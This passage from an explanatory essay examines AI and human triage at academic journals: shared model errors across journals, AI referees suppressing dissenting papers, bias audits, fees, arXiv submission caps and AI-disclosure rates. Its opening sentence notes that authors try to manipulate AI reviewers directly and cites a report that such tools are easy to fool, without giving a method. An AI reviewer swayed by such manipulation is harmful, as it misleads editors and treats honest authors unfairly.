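Some authors have also tried to manipulate AI reviewers directly. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) is about this weakness in the tools.

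### Five journals, one model

If one editor treats an author unfairly, the author can try another journal. Suppose each of five journals wrongly rejects 20% of good papers. If their errors are independent, all five will reject about 3 out of every 10,000 good papers (0.2⁵, or about 0.03%). If they all use the same model and it makes the same mistakes each time, all five will reject the same 2,000.

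Each journal has a 20% error rate in both cases, so none could discover the problem by checking only its own decisions.

Real journals fall somewhere in between. Human editors share some tastes, authors revise their papers between submissions, and two journals can give the same model different instructions. But even partly shared errors matter a great deal. Suppose all five journals use a model that always rejects the same 10% of good papers, and each journal independently rejects one ninth of the rest, so each still rejects 20% of good papers overall. After five attempts, just over 10% of good papers have been rejected everywhere, because resubmission corrects nearly all the independent errors but none of the shared ones.

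Journals could use different models, but this may help less than they expect. Kuhle cites Kim and colleagues, who studied more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies.

Those were test questions, not manuscripts. When researchers compared models on papers, the models shared some biases but not others. All six models in *Style over Substance?* favoured confident writing, but only three of the four in the economics experiment favoured famous authors. An author marked down for being unknown might therefore do better at a journal that uses a different model, but one marked down for cautious writing might not.

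### Filtering out the correction

Shared errors are harder to correct if the same model also decides which papers get published. In Kuhle's theoretical model, a question has a right and a wrong answer. Each careful paper reaches the right answer with probability q, independently of the others. An AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer, but has only a probability r of accepting one that disagrees.

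Suppose the AI's answer is wrong, q is 0.8, and researchers submit 100 careful papers. Eighty are right and disagree with the AI, and 20 are wrong and agree with it.

- If r is 0.5, the journals publish 40 correct papers and 20 wrong ones, and a reader who follows the majority gets the right answer.
- If r is 0.2, they publish 16 correct papers and 20 wrong ones, and the same reader gets the wrong answer.

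In the second case, most published papers agree with the AI's mistake even though no author used AI. If some authors also copy the AI's answer, the majority goes wrong more easily. Kuhle shows that the majority stays right only while the share of papers that copy the AI is below 1 − 1/(q(1 + r)). With q at 0.8, that limit is 37.5% if the referee accepts every dissenting paper, and about 17% if it accepts half of them.

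The result assumes that the referee is no more likely to accept a dissenting paper when the paper is right. This seems too pessimistic for a mathematical proof, which a current model can often check step by step. It is more plausible for a new idea in a field where the evidence is mixed and most of the model's training text contradicts the idea. Human referees can also be hostile to dissent, but they start with different opinions, so a dissenting paper has a better chance of reaching one who can be persuaded.

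### Are human editors any fairer?

The best reply to all this is that human triage is biased too, possibly more so. In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, replacing an unknown author's name with a Nobel laureate's cut recommendations to reject by more than 40 percentage points. In the experiment with GPT-4o mini, switching the affiliation from a famous university to an obscure one changed the corresponding rate by half a percentage point. The two figures aren't comparable, because a Nobel laureate's name is a far stronger signal than a university's, and the model was judging papers that *PNAS* had already published. Howell and colleagues suggest comparing people and models fairly by giving both the same manuscripts. Until someone does so, we can't say which is more biased.

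A model's bias is much easier to measure than a human editor's. An editor who receives the same paper twice will remember it, so researchers usually have to compare how different people treat it. A model keeps no memory between separate requests, so Howell and colleagues could submit the same ten papers repeatedly, and they collected 402,500 answers in about three months. That let them detect a 1% difference in a quality score, which would be almost impossible with human editors.

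This advantage helps authors only if the journal tests the model it uses and acts on the results. A test that varies authors' names would not have revealed the preference for confident prose, and a result for GPT-4o mini from early 2025 is weak evidence about the model a journal might buy now.

A model's bias can also add to the editor's. Suppose an editor sees that a paper comes from MIT and thinks a little better of it, then receives a score from the model that includes a small bonus for MIT. The editor has now counted the university twice. A journal would have to test the editor and the model together to measure the total bias that authors face.

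## How can a journal screen on substance and check that it is fair?

A journal can reduce the harm done by biased models and hurried editors by asking better questions at triage and checking its rejections afterwards. It can also try to receive fewer manuscripts, so that editors have time for both. The table gives the likely effects of the main measures. Most entries are inferences, because there is little direct evidence on how these measures affect triage.

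| Measure | Number of submissions | Telling strong papers from weak | Fairness to authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions about method and evidence | Little effect | Probably better | Better for plain writers, perhaps worse for unusual work |
| Checks of references and data | Small fall | Catches fabricated work, but not dull work | Authors can answer a specific charge |
| Hiding names from the triage editor | Little effect | Loses some real information | Better for unknown authors |
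| Disclosure rules | Little effect | Little help while few authors comply | Worse for honest authors if editors hold it against them |
| Caps on submissions | Falls, unless co-authors take turns submitting | Little direct help | Hits prolific authors, good or bad |
| Fees | Falls | Some help, if authors know how good their papers are | Worse for poorer authors |
| Reasons and appeals | Little effect | Corrects some mistakes | Better, mainly for those who appeal |

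### Questions an editor can answer from the paper

An editor who forms one overall impression of a paper may let the prose influence all of it. A journal could instead have editors write a line in answer to the same few questions about every submission:

- Could this design answer the authors' question?
- Do the data, or the steps of the argument, support the main claim?
- What would readers learn that earlier papers haven't shown?

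An editor who has to name the comparison group will notice if a fluent abstract never mentions one. If the questions took five minutes per paper, a deputy editor at *Organization Science* with 250 manuscripts a year would spend about 21 more hours a year on triage.

Editors would still disagree about what readers would learn, since the three editors studied by Künzli and colleagues differed mainly over originality and relevance. A second reader would help more. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, an editor with a moderately noisy first impression wrongly rejects 16% of good papers. Averaging two independent, equally noisy impressions would cut this to about 8%. A second reader doubles the amount of reading, so a journal might use one only for doubtful cases.

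Fixed questions could also favour conventional studies. Gartenberg and colleagues want editors to tell authors that ambitious research is welcome, even if it is untidy or hard to compare with earlier studies. An editor should be able to answer a question with "no standard method exists yet" without counting this against the paper.

Hiding the authors' names would stop editors from relying on reputation when the questions are hard to answer. The journal's office could keep the title page, check for conflicts of interest and duplicate submissions, and pass only the text to the editors. In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, reviewers recommended rejection 17 percentage points less often when they saw no name than when they saw the unknown author's name. Triage editors may react differently, and they would lose any real evidence an author's record provides about a paper. They could also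 identify many authors by searching for a preprint, so hiding names works only if they don't search.

### Charges that an author can answer

An invented reference is better grounds for rejection than a high AI score, because a wrongly accused author can disprove the charge by producing the cited paper. In May 2026, the preprint archive arXiv said it would ban authors for a year if they submitted careless AI output (Gault, 2026). Its scientific director set the standard as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation" (CERN Courier, 2026). Examples include citations to papers that don't exist, or a model's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers.

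Software that looks up references can wrongly flag real ones. If it searches mainly English-language databases, it may miss a government report from Nepal or an old Portuguese monograph. A journal should therefore ask the author before treating a reference as invented.

Avasthi (2026) proposes checking where the results came from. Real research produces raw data, code and earlier versions, which honest researchers can easily attach and which are hard to fake convincingly for many papers. Software could test whether the statistics follow from the data. Papers with these records would move quickly, and others would wait for a closer look.

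Asking authors to attach their data and code would suit computational biology better than philosophy, which usually has no data to attach, or clinical research, where patient records are often confidential. AI agents can also generate data and code, so a complete set of files may become weaker evidence that anyone did the work.

Gartenberg and colleagues would let editors see AI scores too, as a reason to examine a manuscript more closely before sending it to reviewers. They oppose automatic desk rejection based on the score, partly because they expect authors to game it. An editor who sees a high score first may read the paper less charitably, so revealing the score after the editor has answered the questions about the study would be safer.

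### arXiv's attempts to limit submissions

arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The papers from that second month generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Volunteer moderators check whether each paper meets basic scholarly standards, but they do not peer-review it. Besides the one-year bans, arXiv has introduced three restrictions:

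- **October 2025:** Review articles, which survey earlier research, and position papers in computer science must pass peer review elsewhere before arXiv will consider them.
- **January 2026:** New authors need an endorsement from an existing arXiv author. An academic email address used to be enough.
- **October 2026:** Each person may submit two papers per calendar month and have no more than three active submissions at a time.

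The rule on review articles and position papers leaves the sorting to journals and conferences, which are also short of reviewers. NeurIPS used a detector on its own position papers the following year. The endorsement rule keeps out some people who would flood the archive, but it also makes connections matter more, and good newcomers may not have any.

Submissions to arXiv kept rising in October, the first month of the cap, to a record 42,152 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, or 1% more per day, because October is a day longer. Submissions had grown by nearly 3% a month on average over the previous two years, so the cap may have slowed growth a little, but one month is too short to tell.

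A submission cap can only remove papers from people who exceed it. Suppose 950 people submit one paper each in a month and 50 submit five each, making 1,200 papers. A cap of two would reduce the total to 1,050, a fall of one eighth. If the 50 prolific authors asked colleagues to submit their extra papers, the total wouldn't fall at all. arXiv's cap counts only the person who submits, so the astronomer who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting.

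Avasthi points out that paper mills, which sell fake research papers, can also take turns submitting. The cap would then mostly affect people such as a student posting thesis chapters, or a lab that finishes three papers at once after two years' work. Papers that arXiv rejects also count towards the limit, so if a moderator rejects a paper by mistake, the author loses one of that month's two submissions.

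Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, defends the cap as fair. In a statement quoted by Gault, he says a relatively small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up moderators' time, which can delay other people's work for days or weeks. Avasthi replies that arXiv should then restrict those authors. Moderators could already do so at their discretion, but volunteers then have to decide who is a nuisance. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools.

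A cap on submissions per author would probably help a single journal less. *Organization Science* received 6,957 submissions from 11,887 authors in about five years, so few of them could have sent it two papers a month. Its extra submissions seem to come from many people writing somewhat more.

A journal that runs out of reviewers ends up limiting submissions anyway. The one that rejected Turner's paper for this reason said it could not consider the paper "at this time". By then, he and his collaborators had already prepared the submission. The journal could have closed to new submissions for a month or announced a monthly quota. A first-come, first-served quota would favor fast writers, so a lottery among each month's submissions would be fairer.

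### Fees and who can afford them

Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that journals discuss fees that rise when an author has several papers under submission at once. Most authors would pay little. They worry about overcharging authors who have limited resources or who produce a lot of good work, and they do not present the idea as a settled recommendation.

In Bergstrom and Gross's model, an author submits a paper if its chance of acceptance is at least the cost of submitting divided by the reward for acceptance. Suppose acceptance is worth $5,000 to the author and the effort of submitting is equivalent to $250. The author then submits any paper with at least a 5% chance. Adding a $250 fee raises the minimum to 10%. For an author with much less money, that fee might be as painful as a $1,000 fee would be for the first author, which would raise the minimum to 25%. This author would hold back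 papers that a richer colleague would submit.

A fee that the journal refunds to everyone who passes triage comes closer to Spence's condition for a useful signal, because authors with strong papers pay less on average. If a strong paper has an 80% chance of passing and a weak one has 20%, a $250 fee costs their authors an average of $50 and $200 respectively. Poorer authors would still need waivers, since they have to pay before they know the result. Keeping the fees from rejected papers would also give the journal a reason to reject more papers.

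### One disclosure per thousand papers

In 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidance many journals follow, said that AI cannot be an author and that authors must declare their use of it. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined the rules of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 1,529 had no identifiable policy, 27 banned authors from using AI, and two allowed it without disclosure.

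He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023. Only 76, or 0.1%, disclosed in their methods or acknowledgements that AI had helped with the writing. The share reached 0.43% in early 2025. For that period, the researchers estimated one disclosure for about every 40 papers with signs of AI writing.

AI writing also grew about as fast in journals with policies as in those without. This doesn't prove that the policies failed, because some were probably too new to have affected published papers, and most permit AI use and only ask authors to declare it. But there is little sign that a policy made authors more likely to disclose, since about 70% of the journals had one and those journals published about two thirds of the 76 disclosures.

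The 0.1% figure probably understates how often authors tell journals they used AI, because some journals collect declarations in a cover letter or submission form that readers never see. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) studied manuscripts submitted to 49 BMJ Group journals, which made disclosure compulsory in April 2024. Over the next seven months, authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts, according to Enago's *Only 5.7% Disclosed AI Use! Why Researchers Need Unified Guidelines Urgently*. At 13 JAMA Network journals, the share rose from 1.6% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2025, according to HighWire Press' *AI and Peer Review*.

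These rates are still low next to the 62% of researchers who say they have used AI at some point in their research or publishing, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026). The figures aren't directly comparable, since someone who has used AI once may not have used it on a given paper.

He and Bu suggest that some authors don't know what they have to declare, and that others fear editors and reviewers will think less of their work. A critic quoted in The Scientist's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* calls failure to disclose "a lie", but also blames publishers for vague exemptions such as "light editing".

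A journal could address both problems by asking every author specific questions, such as whether a model translated the text or drafted a section. The journal's office could check the answers against the rules and keep them from the triage editor until after the decision. If the editor sees the answers earlier and dislikes AI, he or she can penalise only the few authors who admit to using it.

### What 53 editors agreed on

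The most detailed recommendations from editors come from the RULE-AP project, which De Cassai, Dost and colleagues (2026) report in *Responsible use of large language models in manuscript authorship*. They invited the editors-in-chief of 147 anaesthesia and pain journals, and 53 agreed to take part or named a delegate. The participants rated statements from 1 to 9 over several rounds. A statement reached "strong consensus" if at least 80% of participants rated it 7 or more, the median was at least 8 and the ratings had little spread. Ordinary "consensus" required 70% and a median of 7.

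There was strong consensus that software may check word counts and required sections, and that models may flag mismatches between the abstract, tables and text if a person verifies them. Consensus was equally strong against basing decisions about novelty, impact or acceptance on a model's output. Editors and reviewers should also disclose any AI they use to assess a paper.

The editors reached only ordinary consensus on triage. They agreed on a narrow statement that a journal-approved model may write summaries to help reviewers triage manuscripts, as long as people still do the evaluation. They did not endorse letting a model recommend desk rejections. De Cassai and colleagues urge particular caution about triage because of the risk of over-automation.

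They strongly agreed that journals should present disclosure as a way to build trust, not as a punishment. But they reached only ordinary consensus that permitted, disclosed AI use should not count against a paper, which may not reassure a nervous author.

These are the opinions of people who run journals, not tests of what works. The panel included no specialists in AI or ethics. Of its 50 members, 37 were from North America or Europe and one was from Africa, so the panel may have given too little weight to problems that mainly affect authors elsewhere.

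### Reasons and appeals

A short reason helps a rejected author decide what to do next. If the paper is out of scope, the author can send it elsewhere unchanged, and if the sample is too small, the author knows that another journal may object too. Turner's rejection letter helped in this way by making clear that nobody had judged the paper. An editor who has answered fixed questions could send the author those answers with almost no extra work.

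An appeal lets the author point out a mistake. If a journal desk-rejects 700 papers a year and 5% of their authors appeal, someone has to read 35 papers again. But confident and well-connected authors may appeal more often. Suppose two groups each have 20 wrongly rejected papers, and the journal corrects the mistake whenever an author appeals. If half of the authors in one group appeal and a tenth in the other, the journal reverses 10 rejections in the first group and 2 in the second.

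arXiv allows appeals against its refusals but gives no feedback with the final decision. Its moderators save time that way, but authors can't learn what was wrong.

### How to audit the rejections

A journal can have fresh readers look at a random sample of desk rejections to find mistakes that nobody complains about. The readers shouldn't know who wrote the papers or what the editor decided, so the journal should mix in some papers that went to review.

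Suppose a journal wants to know whether its triage treats two groups of authors equally, such as first-language and second-language writers. It draws 100 desk-rejected papers at random from each group and has readers assess them. The readers find that 6 papers from the first group and 14 from the second were worth sending to review.

The difference is 8 percentage points. The standard error measures how much a difference like this would typically vary from one random sample to another:

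√(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 100 + 0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.042, or 4.2 percentage points

The gap is therefore 8 ÷ 4.2, or about 1.9 standard errors. Researchers usually want at least 1.96 to call a difference statistically significant, so this sample is slightly too small. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 16 points. The same percentages would just reach significance with about 110 papers per group, but the journal would need about 220 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

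A journal that compared only rejection rates could miss the problem. Suppose each group submitted 500 papers, the editors desk-rejected 300 from each, and the sample percentages hold for all the rejected papers. These submission and rejection counts are invented, as is the number of worthwhile papers that passed triage.

| Invented example | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Desk-rejected | 300 of 500 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
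| Rejected papers worth reviewing | 18 (6%) | 42 (14%) |
| Papers sent to review that were worth it | 132 | 108 |
| Share of worthwhile papers rejected | 18 of 150 (12%) | 42 of 150 (28%) |

The rejection rates are identical, but a second-language author with a good paper is more than twice as likely to have it rejected. An editor could also equalise rejection rates by rejecting more good papers from the group that had been doing better, which would help nobody. The last row is a better test because it compares authors whose papers deserved review. To calculate it, the journal needs the fresh readers' judgments of both rejected papers and papers that went to review.

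Even a clear gap in the last row would not prove prejudice, because one group's good papers might be closer to the borderline, where an impartial editor also makes more mistakes. But it would show the editors where to look, and they could reread the 20 papers from the sample to see what they had missed. They should also invite those authors to resubmit, although many will have submitted elsewhere by then.

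Each paper in the audit needs at least two readers because judgments vary. The three academics in Wall and colleagues' study rejected between 36 and 62 of the same 100 papers. Two half-hour readings of each of the 200 rejected papers would take 200 hours. Readers may also share the editors' dislike of second-language English, which is still noticeable when names are hidden. The journal could have all the papers copyedited first and let the authors check that the meaning hasn't changed. A small journal might have to combine several years of papers or join with others in its field.

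The office also needs to know which group each author belongs to. It could invite authors to state their first language when they submit, and hide the answers from editors. The office can check a detector or screening model the same way, using the papers the software flagged instead of those an editor rejected.

### Can journals fix this, or only universities?

Even with better triage and audits, researchers still have reasons to submit so many papers. Gartenberg and colleagues argue that journals can't fully correct the balance between quantity and quality while universities reward researchers for how many papers they publish. They want universities to disclose publication bonuses, and committees to read candidates' work instead of counting it. Turner also wants hiring and promotion committees to look beyond citation counts and journal rankings.

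Their best evidence comes from comparing business schools that responded strongly to the University of Texas at Dallas ranking with those that responded weakly. They classed a school as responsive if its yearly output in the listed journals rose by more than the median between 1990–2004 and 2005–2020. They matched each responsive school with a less responsive one that had published about as much before 2005.

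Few of the responsive schools' extra submissions after ChatGPT's release were the kind of paper that editors reject most often. Of the extra 0.10 papers a month per school, about 0.06 had AI scores of 15–30%, the group with the lowest desk rejection rate, and only 0.014 scored above 70%. The comparison therefore suggests that career incentives increased the number of AI-assisted papers, but it is weaker evidence that they caused the rise in poor ones.

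The increase was also small, at about five papers a month across 48 schools, compared with the roughly 120 a month the journal received after ChatGPT's release. Incentives could still matter much more than this, because the comparison measures only the difference between more and less responsive schools, and the less responsive ones probably reward publications too. A school's response to the ranking is also an indirect measure of its incentives. Gartenberg and colleagues could not see what each school paid or promised its staff, and a school may have published more because it hired more researchers.

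If AI halves the cost of submitting a paper, Bergstrom and Gross's rule for when to submit implies that a journal could cancel the effect with a fee, and a university could do so by halving the reward for publication. Accepting a larger share of papers, as Hakobyan advises for journals that monitor reviews for AI, would counteract either measure by making more papers worth submitting.

A university has little reason to be the first to stop rewarding articles in the listed journals, because the Dallas ranking counts those articles and the university may fall in it while its competitors rise. Similarly, a journal that charges fees may lose authors to a free competitor. But a journal can hide names at triage or audit its rejections without anyone else's cooperation, and no change in university policy would do those things for it.

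Gartenberg and colleagues acknowledge that many schools resist more subjective evaluation because they worry about fairness and legal risk. Counting papers at least applies the same standard to everyone. A committee that reads the work can be swayed by a candidate's reputation or fluent prose, as an editor can, and it can't hide the candidate's name. The committee also makes too few decisions a year for an audit like the one above to distinguish bias from chance.
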